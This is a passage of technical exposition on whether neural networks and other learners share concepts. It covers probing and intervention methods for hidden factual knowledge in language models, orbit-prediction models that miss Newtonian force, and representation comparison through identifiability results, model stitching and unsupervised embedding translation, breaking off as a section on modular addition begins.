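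A trend that flattens is also evidence against the defence. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 vision models under controlled conditions. They compared them with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains and with the mistakes that primates make in recognising objects. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible score, they fitted these curves:

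Match to brain recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)
Match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. If the first curve holds, no amount of computation will raise the match to brain recordings above 0.48. The second curve approaches a perfect score, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation, so scaling up may be the right answer for behaviour and still be impractical.

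A ceiling found with one kind of learner applies only to that kind. Gokce and Schrimpf found that adding data helped more than adding parameters, and a different objective might raise the ceiling further. The match between vision and language models may also be limited, since *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that their fine-grained agreement drops when the comparison includes many more examples.

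Comparing the concepts of smaller and larger models also tests whether size is the only problem. If it is, a small learner's concepts should be a subset of a larger one's, as A's are when it grows from one unit to three. If small networks reliably used a concept that larger networks with the same data and objective did not, making the small ones bigger might remove the concept, but it would not explain why they had formed it.

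Merged concepts make this harder to test. A learner that represents height and weight separately has no unit for "size", but a simple sum recovers it. The test should therefore check whether a stated set of simple predictors can recover the small learner's concept from the large learner's representations. The loss of 8% to 17% when small language models used larger models' activations leaves this question open. If a slightly more flexible map removed the loss, the larger models would have had the information in another form. If no reasonable map did, the small models might be using something that the larger ones had not kept.

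## Knowledge that a learner has but does not show

A learner with enough capacity, data and training may form a concept but not show it on a particular test. The test may just be a poor way to detect the concept, as with the witness who couldn't describe a face, and the learner need not be hiding anything. Researchers can also examine the activations behind a neural network's answer, but then they have to say what it means for the network to "have" a concept.

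### Four different claims

When people say that a network knows something, they may be making any of four claims:

- The information is in the activations, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work it out from them.
- A simple readout, such as a linear probe, can extract it.
- The network uses it, so changing that information in the activations would change the output.
- The network expresses it in its answers.

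Suppose a network learns to tell sparrows from gulls in photographs. A linear probe may be able to read the colour of the sky from the network's activations, even if nothing later in the network depends on that colour. If most of the gulls were photographed against open sky, the network may also use the colour to tell the birds apart. It still can't report the colour, because its only possible outputs are "sparrow" and "gull".

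A later claim on the list can be true even when an earlier one is false. A network may use information in a form that no linear probe can read. It may also give the right answers without having the concept, like a student who has memorised them.

In 1965 Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Similarly, someone in a "tip of the tongue" state can't retrieve a word they know. The parallel with networks is loose. Speakers draw on competence when they speak, so it is closest to information that a network uses, whereas a probe by itself shows only that information can be extracted.

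### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for a gap of this kind in language models' knowledge of facts. They defined knowledge by ranking. Take every pair of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer to a question, and let S be a function that scores answers using information from the model. Then

K = (pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (all pairs).

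An external score can use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher K than any external score.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows Gemma's probability of giving each answer and the score from a linear probe on its activations.

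| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probabilities rank three of them correctly, so their K is 0.375. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so its K is 1.

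The full study tested three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another language model marked the answers. If the reference answer never came up, the researchers added it to the list of answers. They tried three external scores: the model's probability of giving the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

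The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because its "True" scores were good, so it could show much of this knowledge when asked to check an answer instead of producing one.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under the stricter condition that the model produced no correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

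The probe can't have learned these facts from its training data, because the researchers kept them out of it. It might have learned a general cue, such as how likely the model was to give an answer, since all its correct training examples were the model's first choices. That cue would make the probe score an answer lower if the model never gave it, but other cues are harder to rule out.

### Asking in a different way

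The study used only one wording per question, so another wording might have produced some of the missing answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this without probes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They gave 13 models questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two asking for the item that came later in the article and two asking for the earlier one.

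The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they could reason first. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. Making a model larger may therefore fix a lack of capacity without fixing a problem of elicitation.

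Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds on at least one of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it succeeds on all four of another set. If a model succeeded on each question for 90% of facts, independently of the other questions, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even though all the questions were equally hard. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller.

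Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the article, but 74% when they reversed it. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could therefore recognise a connection they had trouble producing, which is good evidence of elicitation failure.

Reasoning also helped mainly with encoded facts. In models designed for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning let models reach answers to simple factual questions when those answers were otherwise effectively unreachable. However, when a model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be false.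 According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models do not by default reason in the way that best helps recall, but reinforcement learning can improve this.

### How probes mislead

A sufficiently powerful probe can learn a concept that the network never formed. Even a linear probe can be too flexible if there is little data. For example, a linear probe on 768 activations can fit any two-way labelling of 769 inputs, even a random one, unless the inputs line up in a special way. Testing the probe on new inputs exposes this memorisation.

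Testing a probe on new inputs doesn't rule out that the probe itself computes the concept from information the network merely passed along. For example, a linear probe can't compute the xor of two bits directly from the bits, but it can almost always read xor from an untrained network with enough random nonlinear units. Researchers therefore compare a trained network with an untrained one of the same design.

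Another check is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The labels follow no rule, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does almost as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real concept, its success on the concept is weak evidence that the learner has that concept.

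In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used a similar control. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and studied the cases in which the model gave a wrong first word or word fragment a higher probability than the correct one. In 27–31% of these failures, depending on the model, a probe trained on the middle layers ranked the correct beginning above those of up to eight answers to similar questions. A probe trained with randomly chosen "correct" answers did so in 10–15%, so this baseline accounts for between a third and a half of the first probe's successes.

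Two other readouts, both based on the model's own final step for turning activations into words, gave broadly similar totals to the first. But the three methods often identified different questions and agreed on only 10–16% of the failures, so which facts seem to be hidden depends heavily on the readout.

A third control is to probe a different network. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, partly because pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes on the model's own activations did modestly better for facts and no better for mathematics.

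This is a different task from ranking candidate answers, so it doesn't refute the evidence for hidden knowledge. But the same control would be useful there, because if a probe on Mistral's activations ranked Gemma's candidate answers as well as a probe on Gemma's own activations, the ranking would be poor evidence about what Gemma in particular knows.

A probe can also detect something other than its intended target. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned information rather than whether its answer is true. False answers from learned associations can involve almost the same internal processing as correct ones.

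Probes can also miss concepts. A probe may be too simple, or may read the wrong layer or word. A probe's failure to find a concept is stronger evidence that the concept is absent if the same probe reliably finds concepts known to be present.

The amount of help a probe gets can determine whether two learners seem to disagree. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) studied two early language networks, ELMo and BERT. They trained a probe only to distinguish named entities, such as people, places and dates, from other phrases, but let it sort the entities into its own groups. People formed a clear group with ELMo, but with BERT the probe grouped them with countries and nationalities.

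Yet a probe trained with the correct categories sorted BERT's entities well, scoring 0.87 out of 1 overall, while the probe that made its own groups scored 0.48. BERT probably had the information needed to pick out people, but the distinction was less prominent than in ELMo. A study that used only the probe trained with the correct categories could easily have missed this difference.

### Changing the activations

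An intervention can test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. In the bird example, the experimenter could shift the activations in the probe's direction for a grey sky. If the network then outputs "gull" less often, it probably uses the colour of the sky. The experimenter should also try random shifts of the same size, because any large disturbance may change the output.

Ruscio and Thompson took failures in which the correct answer was readable from a middle layer, removed the direction that carried it, and measured the final score of the correct answer relative to its rival. The score fell by 1.4 to 3.5 units, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. A fall of one unit divides the odds of the correct answer against its rival by about 2.7. This suggests that the models were using the information even though they gave the wrong answer, but Ruscio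 and Thompson say they still need to recheck which cases went into this test.

Pushing a network towards the correct answer is much weaker evidence that it knew the answer, because the experimenters must know the answer to choose the direction and could be supplying information that the network lacked. Ruscio and Thompson also increased the support for the correct answer in the final layer to the level typical of successful cases. This made the model choose the correct beginning of the answer in 83–92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for random changes of the same size, but the complete answer was correct in only 31–38% of these cases. The change worked no better when the answer had been readable beforehand.

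A more informative experiment used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. Copying activations from the successful run into the later layers of the failed run produced the correct beginning of the answer in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a successful run on a different question. The model clearly had the fact, since it could give it in one format, but in the other format too little support for the fact reached the later layers.

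A network may use a concept even when an intervention on that concept has no effect. The network may hold two copies of the same information and use whichever is available, so removing only one would change nothing.

### Brief further training

Another test is to train the network a little more on a task that requires the concept. If the network already has the concept in a form it can easily use, it should learn faster or generalise better than a control network that never learned the concept. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of English words improved after it was trained on Dutch ones. This would be stronger evidence of existing knowledge if the same training barely improved the ratings of a model without that knowledge.

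Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with the board game Othello in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained networks to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, and then trained them to say which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer reached 95.6% accuracy on the second task, compared with 75.4% for one that started that task from random weights. For a simpler recurrent network, training on next moves first raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 79.2%.

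Learning to predict moves clearly gave the transformer something useful, but not necessarily a concept of the board. The untrained network also lacked everything else a network can learn from Othello games, such as which moves are common. A better control would have been a network trained for equally long on the same moves in shuffled order.

In a second, more specific test, Vafa and colleagues gave random labels to boards and trained each network on 100 examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The network that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84.

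The trained transformer had particular trouble telling boards apart when they allowed the same next moves. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often produced one that contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the correct moves. These networks seem to have learned a concept that was coarser than the board but enough to predict legal moves.

### Right answers without the concept

Correct answers can therefore hide a missing concept. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, decades before Newton explained those orbits by gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicted orbits had also learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force between a planet and its star is

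F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r².

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems it had not seen. It was then trained briefly on 100 small sets of examples, each for a different quantity calculated from the masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states.

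The model also predicted forces poorly after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of other systems as well and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and none was Newton's law. The search itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple model that had been given the true masses and positions.

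The orbits may not have contained enough information to determine the force, but this can't explain all of the results. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so a learner that sees only positions can hardly estimate m₂. However, the test on our solar system rescaled the forces within each orbit, which removed the effect of mass. The researchers also repeated the study with two bodies of similar mass, whose movements do reveal both masses, and the formula was still wrong.

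*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in 56 models that process images and text. The models did reasonably well on common-sense tasks but struggled with Newtonian physics.

A learner that fails such a test may still have the concept. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without telling them that the second quantity was force. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so they had the concept in some form but did not apply it here.

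In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure partly to its inputs. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own vector, initially random, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. A linear probe recovered only 86% of the variation in position from the learned vectors. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation and added noise during training to stop errors from building up.

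The new networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they received as input. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered about 99.8% of the variation in the orbit's size, shape and orientation, but only about 90% of the variation in force. With two positions, the probes recovered about 99.9% of the variation in force and about 90% of the variation in the orbit. The networks that received more positions also made more accurate predictions.

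These probes show what information can be read from the networks, but not whether the networks use it. Even the 90% figure for force is hard to interpret without a baseline from an untrained network, because force in this simulation depends only on the planet's current position, which every network received as an input.

Still, the result is a good example of a disagreement that doesn't make either concept unreal. Each simulated planet starts at its closest point to the star, so the size, shape and orientation of its orbit fix its entire path. Either half of the path is enough to work out these three properties, and once they are known, one half gives no further information about the other. The three properties are therefore a natural latent between the two halves. The force at a single moment is not, because it doesn't determine the planet's velocity and so leaves the rest of the path open.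 A researcher who tested only for force would have missed the natural latent that the network with the longer view had learned.

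## Different encodings of the same content

Suppose two learners each track the position of a ball on a round table. The first stores x and y, the ball's distances east and north of the centre. The second stores r and θ, the ball's distance from the centre and its angle anticlockwise from east, from 0 to 360 degrees. The formulas x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ convert the second code into the first, and another pair converts the first into the second, so the two learners have the same information about the ball.

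No linear map, even with a constant added, converts one code into the other. Such a map always sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images. In the second code, the midpoint of (1, 0°) and (1, 180°) is (1, 90°). In the first code, these three points are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), but the midpoint of the first two is (0, 0).

If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the table, the best linear probe on the second learner's code recovers none of the variation in x and 54% of the variation in y. An experimenter who trusted this probe would conclude that the learner had no concept of east and west but a rough concept of north and south. The contrast arises only because the angle is measured from east, and measuring it from north would reverse the result.

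### Which differences to ignore

Whether the two learners have "the same representation" depends on which transformations we ignore. The table shows four common choices. Each set of transformations includes the sets above it, so two representations that match in one row also match in every row below.

| Allowed transformations | Example | What matching representations share |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Neuron 12 in one network does the job of neuron 40 in another | The activations themselves, apart from their order |
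| Rotations and reflections | One map has north at the top and another has it on the left | Lengths, distances and angles |
| Invertible linear maps | One map is stretched from east to west | Straight and parallel lines, and whatever a linear probe can read |
| All invertible maps | One file is an encrypted copy of another | Only which inputs they can tell apart |

The last choice is too permissive. An invertible map connects any two codes that lose nothing about their inputs, because we can decode the first to recover the input and then encode that input with the second. A network that recognised faces while keeping every detail of the photograph would match both the raw pixels and an encrypted copy of them. With this choice, we can still detect that a learner has discarded information, as the black-and-white camera does, but we can't distinguish a learner that has worked out who is in the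 photograph from one that has only stored it.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representations is incomplete without a stated group of transformations. A set of transformations is a group if undoing any of them, or applying one after another, gives a transformation that is also in the set. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. Yao and colleagues think it is a family of hypotheses, because researchers who look for such directions differ in which transformations they ignore, and usually don't say which.

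One way to find a concept's direction is to take the average activations for inputs with the concept and subtract the average for inputs without it. Another is to train a linear probe and use its weights. Both methods give a list of numbers of the same length, and researchers often compare the two lists by the angle between them.

Suppose both lists are (1, 1), so the angle is zero. If we record the first unit's activation on a finer scale, so that its values are ten times larger, the difference between averages becomes (10, 1), but the probe's weights must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings as before. The angle is now about 79 degrees, although the network still holds the same information. Rotating the activations would have left the angle at zero. So the claim that the two directions agree makes sense if we treat encodings that differ by a rotation as the same, but not if we do this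 for all invertible linear maps.

The architecture sometimes limits the choice of encoding. An attention layer compares a "query" vector with "key" vectors by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, the network computes the same function, but the angles between its keys change. Yao and colleagues therefore object to explanations of a network's behaviour that rely on those angles. One method for saving memory uses the angles to choose which stored keys to discard, so it could discard the keys for different words in two networks that compute the same function.

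Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that particular network, but they say researchers should check that a property recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. This is a sensible rule for comparing learners. If an angle varies between two runs of the same training procedure, we learn little about the world from finding that it also differs between two kinds of learner.

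The choice of which transformations to ignore also affects claims that networks are converging. Networks with different designs will almost never match if we ignore only rotations and shifts, but they can match too easily if we ignore all invertible linear maps and have few inputs. With 768 units and 500 photographs, for example, some invertible linear map will turn one network's activations exactly into another's, unless the photographs' activation vectors are linearly dependent. Most existing tests of convergence fall between these extremes, because their similarity measures ignore rotation and overall scale. The choice can also affect whether two networks count as using the same algorithm, as in a dispute about networks trained on modular addition.

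### When equal predictions determine the encoding

A principled choice is to ignore exactly the transformations that make no difference to a model's predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this choice for a broad class of models. A model in the class turns each input x into an embedding f(x), a vector of M numbers, and has another vector g(y), an unembedding, for each possible output y. The probability of an output is

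p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products, and the sum runs over all outputs y′. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, and so do standard image classifiers.

The models must also satisfy a diversity condition, which requires the embeddings and the unembeddings each to vary in all M dimensions. More exactly, given a reference input x₀ and a reference output y₀, there must be M inputs for which the vectors f(x) − f(x₀) are linearly independent, and M outputs for which the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. The model therefore needs at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 words and word fragments.

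Suppose two models with the same M satisfy the condition and assign the same probability to every output for every input. Then their embeddings satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A.

The proof is short. The formula for the probabilities gives

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. The M independent outputs give M linear equations, which are just enough to solve for f(x). Each of the M known quantities in these equations is also a linear function of f′(x), so f(x) is a linear function of f′(x).

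Two such models therefore could not make identical predictions if one had x and y as its embedding and the other had r and θ. This result is stronger than the natural latent theorem, which guarantees only that some function connects the two latent variables. But it applies only to the last layer, and nobody has yet proved a comparable result for earlier layers. Two networks could encode position differently in their middle layers and convert those codes to linearly equivalent ones in the last layer.

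### When predictions are only nearly equal

Real networks don't make exactly the same predictions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much their predictions differ. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for each output, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero only when the probabilities are equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be as small as we like even when no linear map connects their embeddings.

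Their construction spaces the labels' unembeddings evenly around a circle of radius ρ. Each picture's embedding points closer to its own label's unembedding than to any other. A second model uses the same circle but puts the labels in a different order and moves the embeddings with them. Both models rank the same label first for every picture, but they can rank different labels second. For a picture of a cat, the second label might be "dog" in one model and "ship" in the other.

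As the circle grows, the preferred label gets nearly all the probability, so the disagreement about the other labels hardly matters. When ρ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The embeddings stayed as different as before. Their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map connects two representations, never exceeded 0.001.

The exact theorem doesn't extend to this case because it depends on the logarithms of all the probabilities, including those of absurd answers. Suppose one model gives "ship" a probability of 1 in 100 million for a picture of a cat, and another gives it 1 in 100,000. If they otherwise agree, the KL divergence is only about 0.00001. But the logarithms differ by 6.9, and the embeddings or unembeddings must differ enough to produce that gap. So if each training input has a single correct label, two models can both come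 arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have embeddings that no linear map connects.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. They trained an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10 ten times, from different random starting points. "Automobile" was next to "truck" and "cat" was next to "dog" in all ten networks. "Airplane" was next to "bird" in only five, and in four of the others "frog" came between them. Two of the networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. One put trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses.

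This is good evidence that networks can perform equally well with embeddings that are not linearly equivalent. But the two networks' predictions were not nearly equal, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than for the constructed models at ρ = 3. The two-number limit probably also exaggerates the problem, because a label on a circle has only two neighbours, whereas this type of classifier normally has 512 dimensions in which to arrange its labels. Some of the difference may also be in content, since the order of the labels affects which wrong answer a network gives the highest probability.

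To restore the guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance between models in which unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. Its main term for an output y is

√Var[log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y)],

where the variance is over inputs. Here s(y) is the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), and s′(y) is the same quantity for the second model. The full distance is the largest of these terms and some similar ones, including terms that compare inputs instead of outputs. If it is at most ε, and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity of the embeddings is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure of dissimilarity first adjusts each embedding linearly, using the model's unembeddings. For the constructed models, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence almost vanished.

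The guarantee is hard to use in practice. It is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for embeddings of two numbers and about 0.00065 for embeddings of 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. The bound is also loose. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to a model's embeddings until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, although the bound allowed values up to 1.

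They also tested whether wider networks have more similar encodings. The networks had to label points on a plane by their direction from the centre, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 possible labels. Each network had three layers of between 16 and 256 units. They trained 20 networks of each width from different random starting points and counted only those with over 90% accuracy. With six labels, 16 of the 20 narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest passed.

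Wider networks made more similar predictions, as measured by the new distance, and had more similar embeddings. Both similarities also varied less between pairs. The accuracy threshold makes it unlikely that narrow networks differed just because they had failed to learn the task, though the wider ones may still have been more accurate. So if a disagreement disappears in wider networks, the narrow ones may still have had the concept but encoded it differently from one another.

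### Stitching two networks together

A more practical test is to build a translator between the two networks and see whether it works. Chen, Merullo and colleagues did this when they ran small language models on activations from larger ones. Their method, model stitching, goes back to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. Researchers train a small new layer, usually linear, to connect the first layers of one network, the sender, to the remaining layers of another, the receiver. When the combination is about as accurate as the receiver alone, many researchers have concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

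*Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) extended the method to networks with different architectures. Unexpectedly, connecting a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another could give high accuracy.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, then showed that stitching can succeed even when the networks have almost nothing in common. They trained a sender to recognise ten plain colours and a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits. They trained and tested the new layer on coloured squares with no digits in them. The stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the receiver alone on the grey digits.

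They also replaced the sender with random numbers. They made one random vector for each class, added noise to produce many examples, and stitched these into a receiver trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was at least 96% when they stitched at the third block of layers or later, compared with 76% for the receiver on real photographs. They also stitched a network trained on photographs into a birdsong classifier, just before its last layer. The combined network sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the birdsong classifier on birdsong.

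Linear algebra explains these results. A linear map can send ten cluster centres to any ten places if the centres are linearly independent. The new layer learns from the training labels where to send each cluster, so it can send "red" to the place the receiver treats as a zero. As long as the clusters are tight, it doesn't matter what they represent. When Smith and colleagues added more noise to the random clusters, accuracy fell.

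These tests trained the new layer on a different task from the receiver's, but the problem also appeared in the usual setting, where the two tasks are the same. Smith and colleagues used coloured digits in which the colour always matched the digit. They stitched a sender that relied on colour into a receiver that relied on the digit, and the combination did better than the receiver alone.

A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues took an existing network trained on photographs with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape, and stitched it into the ordinary ImageNet network. The stitched network reached at most 49% accuracy, while the receiver alone reached 76%. The two networks may represent different things, but the sender may also have been a weak classifier, or training may have missed a good linear map.

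Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tried to fix the method by also testing whether two networks ignore the same details. For each training image, they adjusted random noise until the sender represented the result almost exactly as it represented the original. They then trained the new layer to reproduce the receiver's own responses to these artificial images, and tested it on ordinary ones. If the receiver ignores the same details as the sender, it should respond to an artificial image much as it does to the original, so the new layer can learn the right translation. Otherwise the training responses will be misleading and the new layer should fail the test.

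Athanasiadis and colleagues trained one sender on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. Ordinary stitching made its deep layers look very similar to those of a normal classifier, but under the new test their agreement soon fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting points kept more of their agreement. The new test is a clear improvement on ordinary stitching, although they tried it only on image classifiers and had no independent measure of true similarity to check it against. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a simpler control: stitching from an untrained network to see how much the new layer can learn by itself.

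### Translation without matched examples

In ordinary stitching, the translator learns from labels which cluster goes where. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated without such labels between text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. Their method, vec2vec, used a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so the translator was never given the same passage in both codes.

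The translator is a neural network that maps both kinds of vector into a common space and back out. It is trained to produce vectors that a second network, itself trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, classifies as real. It is also trained to recover nearly the same vector after translating it to the other kind and back, and to preserve how similar vectors are to one another.

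To test it, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and checked whether the closest of 8,192 vectors in the other model belonged to the same passage. They used five models, which gave 20 combinations of source and target. In the 14 combinations where the two models were built on different underlying networks, translated vectors matched the correct passage 82–100% of the time, while untranslated vectors almost never did. The other six combinations are weak evidence that the translator works, because their untranslated vectors already matched 99–100% of the time.

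The average similarity between translated vectors and their targets is less informative than the number of correct matches. For one pair of models the average was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. A rival method scored 0.85 but found almost none of the correct matches.

The criticism of stitching mostly doesn't apply to these results. Nothing about ten random clusters shows which of ten other clusters each one belongs with. The translator has to infer this from the arrangement of the vectors. If the vectors formed a round Gaussian cloud, every rotation would fit equally well, and the translator could not find the right one. The models must therefore share an arrangement that is irregular enough to match up. But similar training texts and objectives could have produced that arrangement, so these results are much better evidence that the models hold similar content than that the content is natural.

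The translator was less reliable on unfamiliar material. It had learned from search queries and Wikipedia passages, and on medical records its accuracy for the same 14 combinations ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, accuracy on the familiar kind of text ranged from 0% to 72%. It is unclear how much of the drop on medical records comes from the different content, because training was so unstable that Jha and colleagues ran it several times for each pair and kept the best result.

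A much simpler translator, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), matched or beat vec2vec using 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million, and it ran on an ordinary processor. Dar grouped each model's vectors into clusters and matched clusters across models by how similar each was to the other clusters in its own model. Dar then used the matched clusters to calculate the rotation that best aligned the two sets of vectors, and refined it repeatedly. The final map was linear and close to a rotation, so the encodings of these text models seem to differ by little more than a rotation. *DuoJEPA* (2026) gives a reason to expect this for some other models, whose training constrains the overall distribution of the embeddings but not their orientation.

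Other differences in encoding are harder to remove. Bangachev and colleagues treat a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the object. On their account, models represent the same attributes of an object but differ in the direction and strength they give each one. When they extracted short lists of active attributes from the activations, the lists often agreed more across models than the activations had. Subtracting each model's average activation and scaling all vectors to the same length also consistently increased agreement. So some of the apparent disagreement between these models was only in the encoding.

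### How much translation it takes

A study should report not just whether a translation succeeded but also what kind of translator it used, how large the translator was, how many examples it needed and whether those examples were matched or labelled. The study should test translation on new inputs and in both directions, since one learner's content may include the other's.

The amount of data can change the conclusion. Jha and colleagues translated between two models, GTE and GTR, using a million GTR vectors and varying the number of GTE vectors:

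| GTE vectors | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

A researcher who stopped at 10,000 vectors could easily have concluded that the two models had little in common.

The translator's size matters because a large one, like a powerful probe, can learn the missing concept by itself. Its type matters too, because a rotation of a 768-dimensional space has 294,528 adjustable parameters but can only turn the space as a whole.

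A useful baseline is to train the same kind of translator on the raw inputs. Suppose the translator needs 200 examples to recover the first learner's concept from the second learner's activations, and 200,000 to recover it from the raw inputs. The second learner has then already computed most of what the concept requires, and the two learners differ mainly in how they encode it. If the translator needs 200,000 examples in both cases, the second learner has kept the information but has not made the concept easier to extract.

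For the ball on the table, a linear translator fails no matter how much data it has, but a translator that can use sines and cosines needs only two short formulas.

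## Modular addition: a disagreement that changed with the level of description

Two networks can look alike or different depending on how much detail the comparison includes. One example is a dispute about networks trained on modular addition, (a + b) mod n, in which numbers wrap around at n. Most of the dispute is about n = 59, where 40 + 30 = 11.

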